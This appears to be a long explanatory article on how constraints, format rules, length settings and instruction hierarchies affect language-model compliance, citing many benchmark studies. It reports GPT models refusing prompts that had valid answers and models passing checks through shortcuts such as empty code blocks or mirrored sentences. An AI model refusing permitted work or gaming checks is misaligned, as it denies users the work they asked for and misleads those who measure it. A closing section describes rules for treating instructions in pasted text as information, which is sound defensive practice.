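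These are the best of nearly a hundred candidates, so an unrelated sentence chosen at random would probably help less and might do harm. The instructions also had to tell the model to answer the question directly, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the search shows that a prompt can affect a model in ways its meaning doesn't explain. Batorski and colleagues also found unrelated instructions that made models give even or prime numbers, usually more reliably than a plain command to do so. So if accuracy falls after a constraint is added, that doesn't prove that obeying the constraint distracted the model.

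### The dispute over format rules

Programs that use a model's answers often need them in a fixed format such as JSON, with a labelled field for each piece of information. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, enforce it through constrained decoding, or both. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks but helped with some classification tasks. The required format was simple, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that specialises in enforcing formats, objected to the finding in *Say What You Mean* because the prompts for formatted and ordinary answers differed. In one task, which required joining the last letters of four names, the model got less than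 10% right in JSON. The prompt for that test told the model to use a tool but didn't mention JSON or list the fields.

Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the format and included an example. Llama 3 8B then got 73% of the answers right when the prompt asked for JSON and 77% when software also enforced it. That difference is only six questions out of 150, so it is weak evidence about enforcement. The rise from under 10% is much better evidence that the original prompt caused the low score. The method of extracting answers also mattered. When Kurt applied a strict search pattern to a set of recorded answers from the original study, 35% counted as correct, while a more flexible pattern raised the figure to 61%.

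Lee and colleagues tested the same prompts with and without constrained decoding to separate the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They used JSON and three other formats on problems in mathematics, science and logic, with thinking turned off. Requesting a format without enforcing it lowered the average accuracy of all six open models, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without enforcement.

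Three newer closed models did slightly better with a format request than without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, while Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. Much of the gain for Grok and GPT-5.4 nano came from logic puzzles, where filling in a reasoning field seems to have made them work through the clues more reliably. A format request can therefore improve accuracy if it prompts useful work that the model would otherwise skip.

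For the open models, the damage seems to come from having to reason and format at the same time. Most of the formatted answers were shorter than the ordinary ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong when they became much shorter or much longer. The result for the much shorter answers fits the evidence that cutting an answer can lower its quality. Lee and colleagues then let the models answer freely and convert the answer to the required format in a second step. Compared with doing both at once, this improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in 2.

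### Large formats and limited output

Format requests can reduce accuracy much more when the format is elaborate. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a JSON format with fields for the known values, the approach, each step of the solution and its verification. The format instructions were 1,774 characters long. As a control, Fan used a detailed prompt requesting the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows the percentage of difficult mathematics problems that three models solved.

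| Model | Short prompt, free reasoning | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 36 points mostly because of the output limit. Nearly half of its JSON answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and with a limit of 8,192 tokens it solved 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and a higher one hardly helped it. Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning when a model has little capacity to spare. Haiku also solved 90.3% with a much shorter format that had one field for reasoning, so its loss doesn't really conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that formats did not harm Haiku's performance.

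The result for Sonnet is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison of formats, Sonnet first solved 93% of the problems with the elaborate format, but only 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service. Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so any such change must have affected the elaborate format in particular, and a user would have seen the drop whatever its cause.

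A larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems, but only 91.0% when it had to use JSON. The difference is seven problems, which could be chance. With thinking turned on, Opus solved 94.7% in JSON. Fan also describes a study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### When enforcement helps

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcing a format can't reduce the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the format must allow the correct answer. Let *P* be the probability that the model gives the correct answer without enforcement. At each step *t* of that answer, let *Z*ₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the format allows. Blocking the other tokens increases the probability of the allowed ones in proportion,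 so the new probability of the correct answer is

*P* / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ),

with one factor for each step up to the last. No factor can exceed 1, so dividing by them can't make *P* smaller. If *P* is 0.6 and the factors multiply to 0.8, the probability rises to 0.75.

In experiments with six Qwen models on the last-letters task, enforcement raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points when the prompt and the reasoning stayed the same. The software enforced the layout and also ruled out answers that couldn't be valid. Nguyen and colleagues note that enforcement isn't guaranteed to help when it also restricts the reasoning, because it may block a good line of thought along with bad ones.

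In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-5.4 nano for XML, a format with labelled fields, lowered its accuracy in mathematics by about 3 points, but enforcing XML lowered it by 59. The model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano didn't have this problem with the same prompt. Enforcing JSON didn't lower GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy, probably because its developers had trained it mainly on that format.

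The proof also leaves open whether asking for a format changes the reasoning. That is the relevant risk for someone typing a request into a chat. It appears small for recent models and simple formats, and larger for small models that must fill in many fields while working on a hard problem. None of these comparisons includes the GPT-6 models.

### A router's flag left in the prompt

None of these studies tested a flag that a router had already used and then left in the answering model's prompt. "[Flag: Smallest model]" is much shorter than the constraints that Qi and colleagues added, and it doesn't require anything of the answer, so it should be less likely to conflict with the task. But if the flag leads a chat model to give a plainer answer, the model may skip some of the reasoning that a hard problem needs.

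An operator could test this by running the same questions with the flag, without it, and with a neutral label of the same length, such as "[Ref: Northern office]". The comparison should include every question and count both the answers that became wrong and those that became right. If the flag and the neutral label changed accuracy by the same amount, the words "smallest model" wouldn't be the cause.

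## What happens when several constraints are given at once

If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it will meet all of them 73% of the time when there are three and 59% of the time when there are five (0.9⁵). To meet all five in 90% of its answers, it would have to meet each one about 98% of the time. A model that handles single constraints well can therefore fail often on a prompt with several, even if the constraints don't make each other harder to meet, a point on which studies disagree.

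### From one constraint to twelve

The most detailed figures come from Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, published in August 2026. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint, all checkable by a program. Software put 1 to 12 of them into each prompt in random order and rejected combinations it recognised as impossible. A prompt with four constraints might ask for a short essay about renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences, with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered about 4,500 prompts each.

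Let *k* be the number of constraints in a prompt. Average compliance per constraint, across all models and types, closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

The formula gives a compliance rate of 72.0% for a single constraint, and each further constraint lowers the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted it to prompts with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by only 0.2 percentage points on average. At eight constraints, average compliance is about 41%, but joint compliance (meeting every constraint at once) is 5.7%. At twelve, average compliance is 29% and joint compliance is 1.4%.

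GPT-5.5 did best, with joint compliance falling below half only at seven constraints. It fell below half at six for Claude Opus 4.7, at four for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at three or fewer for the other 12 models. Kimi K2.6 failed more than half of the prompts that had just one constraint.

The test conditions affected this ranking. Vasileva limited most models to 4,096 tokens per answer but allowed 16,384 for Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked second with the larger limit and tenth with the smaller one. Models also had to put their answer between two markers. If the markers were missing, the program checked the whole output, including any reasoning, so a correct answer could fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%, so their scores are weak evidence of how many constraints they can handle.

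### Why the averages can't simply be multiplied

If every model had an independent 41% chance of meeting each constraint, it would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸). The measured rate of 5.7% is about 70 times higher. The 41% is an average over strong and weak models and over easy and hard constraints, and multiplying it by itself doesn't account for those differences.

Suppose one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another meets each 2% of the time, for an average of 41%. With eight constraints, the stronger model meets all of them in 17% of its answers and the weaker one practically never does, so their average joint compliance is about 8%.

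The real models differed almost as much. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. Raising each of the 15 models' rates to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%, and three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5. Differences between constraints have the same effect, because a prompt with eight easy ones has a good chance of being met in full. Some answers also fail nearly every constraint at once. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a prompt that had a valid answer, about half of the failures were refusals.

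### What "nearly independent" means

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. Among prompts with the same number of constraints, a model that misses one is hardly more likely than usual to miss another. She measured this with φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Across 601 pairs of constraints, φ averaged 0.067. If a model meets each of two constraints half the time, it meets both in 25% of its answers when φ is 0 and 26.7% when φ is 0.067.

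The few strongly linked pairs of constraints depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a prompt may ask for an exact number of sentences whose first letters spell a word. A model that writes one sentence too many breaks both constraints. φ for this pair is 0.50.

Constraints that are independent in this sense can still become harder to satisfy as their number grows, and in Vasileva's data most of them did. She calculated φ separately for each number of constraints, so it measures only whether particular pairs fail together.

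She also compared joint compliance with the product of the constraints' average pass rates. Joint compliance was 26 percentage points higher than this product with one constraint and 1 point higher with twelve. The gap probably arises because the averages include low pass rates from prompts with many constraints. It doesn't show that models are good at combining a few constraints, since it appears even when there is only one.

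Almost no pairs of constraints help or hinder each other, so a user gains little by looking for constraints that go well together and much more by making each one more reliable. With eight independent constraints, raising compliance on each from 90% to 95% raises joint compliance from 43% to 66%.

### Whether extra constraints make each one harder

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues also found that joint compliance falls sharply as constraints are added, but compliance with individual constraints does not. They gave 14 models conversations with one to three format rules, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. Average joint compliance fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, while compliance with each rule stayed between 33% and 40%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every rule in 48.4% of the tasks.

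Vasileva's formula predicts a fall from 72% to 61% over the same range. Task selection may explain part of the difference, because Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied all its rules in at least one of eight attempts. A hard rule is more likely to pass this filter alone than with two others, so the tasks with three rules may contain easier rules. Xu and colleagues later evened out the mix of rule types, which would have reduced this effect but may not have removed it.

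### Which constraints fail first

In Vasileva's test, models did best on constraints they could satisfy with a single decision, such as leaving out a word. They did worst when they had to count exactly or keep track of something throughout the text. The table shows compliance in percent when a constraint was the only one in the prompt, and on average over all prompts with 1 to 12 constraints.

| Constraint | Alone | All prompts |
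|---|---:|---:|
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100 | 54 |
| Put the sentences in alphabetical order | 91 | 44 |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100 | 40 |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86 | 30 |
| Never repeat a word | 47 | 28 |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22 | 13 |

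Models can reliably follow a constraint given on its own but fail to follow it when others are added. They wrote the right number of paragraphs essentially every time when that was the only constraint, but in only 40% of cases overall. Each added constraint reduced compliance, as a share of its original level, about twice as much for rules about structure as for rules about particular words and letters.

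Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses, so an answer of 48 words to a request for 50 scored about 0.96. For the rule against repeating a word, the average partial score was 79%, but only 28% of answers passed. The models evidently understood the rule but repeated a word somewhere. For a scene description in JSON, both figures were 68%, because an answer was usually either right or badly wrong. As prompts included more constraints, compliance tended to fall faster for constraints with a large gap between partial score and pass rate (a correlation of −0.58).

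Avoiding a letter was an exception. Models managed it 47% of the time when it was the only constraint and 45% of the time with eight or more. When they tried and failed, 71% of the violations were in the first fifth of the response. Extra constraints may matter less here because models usually break the rule early or not at all.

Models sometimes satisfy constraints by taking shortcuts. When a prompt required a certain number of code blocks, 82% of the passing answers contained empty blocks. Another constraint required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted its sentences, counted the words and made corrections, but two of the three pairs that should have matched still differed by a word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, though a reader would probably prefer Claude's answer.

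### When constraints conflict

Vasileva wrote 444 further prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as one that forbids the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model passed any of them. The table shows how often models followed each of the conflicting constraints, for three kinds of conflict.

| Constraint that usually survived | Compliance | Constraint that models usually broke | Compliance |
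|---|---:|---|---:|
| Include given words | 73–100% | Avoid a letter in those words | 0–7% |
| Use no digits | 84–91% | Include numbers or equations | 0–4% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 7% |

The pattern hardly changed when the conflict was mixed in with other constraints. When prompts contained four to eight constraints, outputs included the required words 82–89% of the time and omitted the banned letter at most 4% of the time.

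Vasileva interprets these rates as priorities, but difficulty could explain some of them. A model that leaves out "telephone" to obey the ban on "e" will probably still use an "e" elsewhere and so break both constraints. To learn which constraint the model prioritized, a researcher would have to read its reasoning or ask it which one it dropped.

A model can also tell the user that the request is impossible, but the checking program gives no credit for that. GPT-5.2 failed to avoid a forbidden letter 493 times, and 443 of those failures were refusals whose explanations contained the letter. The Llama models and Grok 4.1 never refused in this way. When two requests conflict, an explanation is more useful than a silent violation. But the GPT models also refused many prompts that had a valid answer, so a refusal from them doesn't prove that the requests conflict.

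### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the answer made almost no difference. With eight constraints and the same token limit, her fitted curves put compliance per constraint at about 64% with or without the plan. The larger token limit helped more than the plan. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three.

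For self-correction, each model received its own answer and was asked to check and revise it. Joint compliance rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not improve for Claude Opus 4.7.

The last remedy was to generate five answers and count a success if any of them met every constraint. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability

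1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If attempts were independent, a model with a 20% chance of success on each would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. The largest gains in the test were 22 to 24 points, while independent attempts would have gained 51 to 54. The five answers almost always had different wording, but the models kept failing the same prompts. Retrying also requires a way to find the good answer. A program can do this for word counts, but someone who wants a friendly tone would have to read all five answers.

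### What built-in thinking changes

A model's trained thinking mode lets it plan a draft and revise it. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compared five sizes of Qwen3 on IFEval with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on size. On 10% to 20% of prompts, a model passed in one mode and failed in the other, but the gains and losses largely offset each other.

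In Qwen3, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points for constraints that required counting or coordinating parts of the whole answer. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points for constraints on exact local form, where one stray word or punctuation mark breaks the rule. Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing which constraints improved and which declined, so the Qwen3 results were bound to differ between the groups. He also applied the same groups to four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan, which provide better evidence. Thinking raised their compliance by 10.6 to 20.1 points for the first group and lowered it by 5.3 to 9.6 points for the second.

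Longer answers seem to cause much of the harm, since they give the model more chances to break a constraint. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers within 30% of each other in length, the loss for exact constraints shrank from 8.5 to 1.6 points. Thinking about a constraint also didn't ensure that the model followed it. For planning constraints, the relevance of the written reasoning to the constraint barely correlated with success (about 0.02).

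Xu and colleagues found that thinking helped much more on their harder format rules. It raised joint compliance from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. For gpt-oss-120b, joint compliance rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. But the Qwen models' average output also grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

The two results are compatible. Qwen3 models without thinking already passed about three quarters of IFEval prompts at most sizes, so thinking had less room to improve their results, and the Qwen3.5 models are newer. Following several precise rules at once also requires the coordination that thinking improved in the earlier study. A user with a single rule, such as no commas, has less reason to turn thinking on than one who sets a word range, a required keyword position and a fixed layout.

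### Constraints that people actually write

Everyday preferences are usually easier to meet than format rules few people ask for, such as avoiding the letter "e" or making sentence lengths form a palindrome. Besides format rules, Xu and colleagues tested requests about matters such as tone, audience and persona, with a language model judging compliance with most of them. The models met 90.6% of these requests, more than twice the rate for format rules. However, the tasks averaged 6.8 requirements, and the models met all of them in only 53.0% to 76.5% of tasks. On average, they met every requirement in 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements and 28.3% of those with 15 to 20.

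Claude Opus 4.6 came first on these everyday requests, but it had several advantages. It wrote the tasks and was one of the three judges, and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that it had solved.

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WildIFEval* from 7,523 first messages that real people had typed in public chats. GPT-4o split each message into its constraints, which gave 24,731 different constraints and an average of 3.25 per message. The most common kinds concerned what to include, avoid or emphasise. The best of 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, met every constraint in 70% to 75% of tasks. A model that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would do about as well (0.9^3.25 is 71%).

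Compliance with individual constraints did not fall as the number of constraints rose, as in the format test by Xu and colleagues. Length limits were the hardest to follow, layout was also difficult, and requests to emphasise something were the easiest. Newer models would probably score higher overall.

Canaverde and colleagues drew 1,446 constraints from the same collection of chats and tested 11 models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 2026. At the start of a conversation, average compliance was lowest when the user gave three constraints together. They had removed constraints that models usually satisfy without being asked, such as answering in proper English, so the constraints they tested are harder on average than the ones people type.

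These studies rely on language models as judges, which may make compliance look better than it is. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test by Harada and colleagues with ten checkable instructions at once. The model judged that 65.7% of answers followed all ten, while checking with a program gave 21.3%. Judge models can easily miss counting errors, so they may overstate compliance less for requests about tone or content.

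How many constraints a model can handle depends heavily on what they are. Vasileva puts the limit of reliable performance at five or six and notes that this resembles estimates of human working memory. But Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, could apply 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy when each rule only replaced one word with another. He also cites a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which the best of 20 models included about 340 (68%) of 500 required words in a business report. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that performance dropped distinctly for nearly all models once a prompt had more than 15 constraints.

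Even when rules are simple, a model may not follow all of them if the list is long. If a model had a 95% chance of following each of 37 rules, and these chances were independent, it would follow all 37 only 15% of the time. Instructions for real AI agents are harder still, because they mix format, content, conditions and tool use. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark of such instructions, on which even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

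## Where the request is placed and how long it lasts

A user who wants short answers can use a setting, write the request into the system prompt or saved custom instructions, add it to the current message, or rely on a message sent earlier in the conversation. The last three can use the same words, but they differ in how long the request lasts and whose instruction it counts as.

### What the model receives

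A language model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so it has no memory of earlier messages unless the software sends them again. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also sends a file called CLAUDE.md with each request, so a user can write a standing instruction there, such as "keep answers short", instead of retyping it. ChatGPT has a menu for some preferences. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe settings for base style and tone, warmth, and emoji use.

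| Place | What the model receives | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A value that software may turn into text, or nothing if the setting is a cap | Every request sent with that value |
| System prompt or saved instructions | The words, usually before the conversation | Every conversation that includes them |
| Current message | The words, next to the task | At least the next answer |
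| Earlier message | The same words, further back | Until a later message replaces them or the software drops them |

Some settings reach the model as text in the prompt. Anthropic's *Effort* says that the effort level of a request "shapes the rendered prompt", which is the final text assembled for the model. OpenAI's verbosity setting may work in a similar way. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant reported that GPT-5.1 receives a line stating the desired verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, with "low" written as 1, "medium" as 2 and "high" as 5. If this unofficial report is right, choosing "low" adds a written request that the model can misjudge like any other. The thread began with a complaint that "low" had no effect.

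### What the length settings control

OpenAI gives developers separate fields for reasoning effort and verbosity. According to *Using GPT-5.4*, reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model generates before it responds, and verbosity controls how long the response is. Low verbosity makes the answer more concise and reduces comments in code, but leaves the reasoning mostly unchanged. Concise answers can be better or worse depending on the use, according to the guide. OpenAI still recommended low verbosity for concise responses from GPT-5.5.

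Although Anthropic's effort field covers the written reply as well as thinking and tool calls, Anthropic says that changing it doesn't reliably shorten Claude Opus 5's responses and barely affects the length of Claude Fable 5.2's. It tells developers to ask for a length in the prompt instead. Lowering the effort on these models may therefore reduce the thinking without shortening the reply.

Lower effort can also make a model follow other constraints less reliably. Anthropic recommends high effort for Claude Haiku 5.5 when a task requires strict instruction following. At low effort, the model is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when the agent prompt is long.

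When a prompt conflicts with the verbosity setting, the prompt can still have some effect on length. OpenAI says that the setting determines a general range of tokens, and that developers and users can steer the length within this range through their prompts. A user who asks for a thorough explanation at low verbosity should therefore get a longer answer than one who doesn't, though perhaps a shorter one than the same request would get at high verbosity.

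Prompt wording can also make up for a low effort setting. If a developer has to keep Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort, Anthropic suggests telling the model that the task involves several steps and asking it to think carefully. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none", OpenAI similarly suggests asking the model to outline its steps before answering. With reasoning off, the outline has to go in the visible answer, so this works against a request for short answers.

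### Limits that software enforces

Verbosity and effort influence what the model writes, but a maximum token count makes the software stop the model when it reaches the limit. The field for this limit in OpenAI's current interface is max_output_tokens. In an example on OpenAI's help page about response length, the prompt asks for a summary of about 80 words and the field caps the output at 120 tokens. At a typical four tokens for every three English words, the cap falls at about 90 words, so a summary that ran 15% over the request would lose its ending.

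The cap guarantees a maximum length, but truncating an answer harms it more than asking for a shorter one, as in the MinimalLM tests. On Claude models, the cap also includes thinking, even if it isn't returned to the developer, so Anthropic recommends a large cap at higher effort levels.

Developers can also stop the output when a chosen string appears. OpenAI's example uses "6." to end a numbered list after the fifth item. That works if the model numbers its items as expected, but it would also cut the list short if the second item ended with "in 2026."

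OpenAI has no setting for a minimum length. Software can cut a response short but can't supply the content to lengthen it, so OpenAI's help page tells developers to put a minimum in the prompt. A user who wants long answers therefore depends on the model to follow that instruction, and models did not reliably follow high minimums in LIFEBench.

### When the operator wants something else

A user may ask for short answers in a product whose operator has asked for long ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should handle such conflicts.

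OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by system-level rules, developer instructions, and user instructions, so a developer's instruction overrides a conflicting one from a user. Guidelines come last and are defaults that a user can override, even implicitly. OpenAI's release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to this order.

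Suppose a developer's prompt tells the model to answer every question in at least three paragraphs, and a user writes "keep answers short". Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should write three paragraphs, though it could make them brief. If the developer said nothing about length, the user's request would override OpenAI's defaults.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for Anthropic's models. Operators, the companies and individuals who build on Claude, can adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further within the operator's. Operators can also stop users from changing something, such as the language of the replies. The document does not make this order strict and leaves more to the model's judgement. For example, the instruction "reply in English" in a system prompt could be a default for users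 who express no preference or a rule that they can't change, and the model has to work out which the operator meant.

A person's authority depends on where they write an instruction. Askell and colleagues say Claude should distinguish operators from users by their role in the conversation, and one person can have both roles. A developer who writes "keep answers short" in the system prompt of their own app is an operator, but has a user's authority when typing the same words into the chat.

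Operators often have no reason to insist on a style. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.4 includes a sample prompt that lets users override the default style, tone and formatting, but not constraints on safety, honesty, privacy or permissions. Lawfare quotes a similar instruction from Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, which tells the model to leave out bullet points, headers and bold text whenever a person explicitly asks it to.

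Style requests can also affect substance. In one Model Spec example, a developer has told a mathematics tutor to give hints and never the full solution. A student who wrote "answer with just the number" would seem to be asking for a short reply, but complying would break the developer's rule. The tutor could still keep its hints short.

Instructions can also come from files such as AGENTS.md, which contain standing instructions for agents. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to these files than earlier models, and unclear or conflicting guidance in them may make it pause its work. OpenAI strongly recommends checking the files and supplies a sentence for the prompt that gives priority to the user's explicit instructions. Without that check, a forgotten line asking for detailed reports could conflict with a request for a short one.

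### Whether models keep to the order

These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec. Researchers have tested the order of priority with harmless conflicts between formatting instructions, where a program can check which instruction the model followed.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2025) put one constraint in the system message and a conflicting one in the user's message. Each is easy to follow alone, but a model can't satisfy both, such as when one demands a response entirely in English and the other entirely in French. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives another of their conflicts, in which the system message requires at least 10 sentences and the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 5. Some versions repeat the task in both messages, and others surround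 the constraint with a longer, more detailed instruction.

A fair test has to account for what a model tends to do anyway. Suppose a model answers in English 90% of the time when the system message demands English and the user demands French, and 80% of the time when the demands are swapped. Testing only the first arrangement would make the model look strongly obedient to the system message, which it follows only 20% of the time in the second. Moving the demand for English changed the share of English answers by just 10 percentage points, so the model mostly has a preference for English.

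The scores for the system message and the user also don't have to add up to 100%. In the blog post example, a seven-sentence answer satisfies neither.

Geng and colleagues concluded that separating the system message from the user's message did not create a reliable order of priority, even for simple formatting conflicts. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, but *How Language Models Choose Sides* (August 2026) found that the problem persisted. It tested eight models on 41 conflicts over format, wording and style. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user's message, and for others the placement made no difference. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave more weight to the system message.

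When the user and the system message conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but its internal activity contained information about which one it would follow. For each conflict, the researchers found a direction in that activity associated with the outcome. They then averaged these directions and shifted the model's activity along the average while it was answering, which raised its compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. Directions chosen mainly for how well they separated the outcomes across all the conflicts together did not give comparable control. The experiment covered one model and four of the 41 conflicts, and users of a closed model can't repeat it through a chat window.

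The small OctoBench test of a word limit in the system prompt also involved this kind of conflict, and none of the three models always kept to the limit. An operator therefore can't assume that a style instruction in the system prompt will override a user's conflicting request, even when it should.

### How long an earlier request lasts

Within a conversation, the Model Spec lets a later instruction replace a conflicting earlier one from the same source. A user who writes "keep answers short" and later asks for a detailed guide should get the detailed guide. It is less clear whether the next answer should be short again. The Model Spec tells the model to assume, where plausible, that earlier context still matters, which favours a return to short answers. Qwen3's typed tags follow a simpler rule, in which the last tag always applies.

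Users can avoid the ambiguity by stating how long a request should last. OpenAI advises developers who change instructions during a conversation to say what has changed, what still applies, and whether the change affects only the next turn. One of its examples limits a request for a five-bullet plan to "the next response only" and keeps all other instructions in force. A user can make the same distinction by writing either "keep this answer short" or "keep all your answers short from now on."

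Even when an instruction remains in force under these rules, the model may fail to apply it. PrefEval, the benchmark in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), measures this. It contains 3,000 pairs of a preference and a question, covering 20 topics. The user states or implies the preference early in the conversation and asks the related question after other exchanges. A good answer takes the preference into account even though the question doesn't repeat it.

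When models were not explicitly prompted to consider the user's preference, the rate at which they followed it fell below 10% in conversations of 10 turns. Those conversations contained only about 3,000 tokens, well within what the models could read, so the models still had the preference in their input but failed to use it. Further training on PrefEval's examples improved the results, including in longer conversations, so the failure was at least partly due to a gap in training.

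"Keep answers short" is probably easier to retain than many of these preferences because it applies to every answer. A dislike of spicy food matters only when a later question concerns food, and the model then has to connect the two. Earlier short replies may also help, since OpenAI's help page says that examples of a consistent length encourage a model to continue the pattern. By the same reasoning, one long reply could weaken it. The figure of under 10% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often models obey an old request for brevity.

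The result also dates from early 2025. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 drifts less from a tone over long answers, and that GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements and answers side questions without losing track of the broader task. These are the developer's descriptions, without measurements, and holding a tone through one long answer is easier than remembering a preference across many turns.

Repeating a request such as "Keep it short" adds only a few tokens to a message and makes clear that the request still applies. Saved instructions are more convenient because the software includes them automatically, but in a long conversation they may be even further from the latest question than the user's first message.

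In a very long conversation, the request itself may be lost. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds what the model can process, the software drops part of it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened. GPT-5.4 can work with up to a million tokens and supports compaction, which condenses earlier context so that long jobs can continue. The condensed version might keep the facts of the task but lose a style instruction from the first message, such as a request for short answers. The user could repeat the request, but only after noticing that the answers had grown longer.

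Settings don't fade in this way. In GPT-6, a change to the reasoning effort during a conversation lasts until the developer changes it again. But the same value can have a different effect later. In early 2026, OpenAI found that an update had unintentionally reduced the thinking time of ChatGPT's "Extended" setting for GPT-5.2, and it restored the earlier level on 4 February. Anthropic warns that the same effort level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. Defaults differ too, so a request that omits the effort field runs at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5 but at high effort on Opus 5. By contrast, a written limit such as "at most 50 words" has the same meaning on every model, although some models follow it better than others.

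### Flags in pasted text

A system shouldn't treat every string that looks like a flag as the user's request, because people often paste text that someone else wrote. In their documents, both companies instruct the model to treat instructions in quoted or shared material as information unless someone with authority says otherwise.

An example in the Model Spec shows how a developer can give quoted text limited authority. The developer of a shop's assistant pastes in a customer's saved communication preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include instructions to add a closing line thanking the customer for shopping there and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should add the closing line but refuse free shipping. Under the Model Spec, leaving out the line is also an error.
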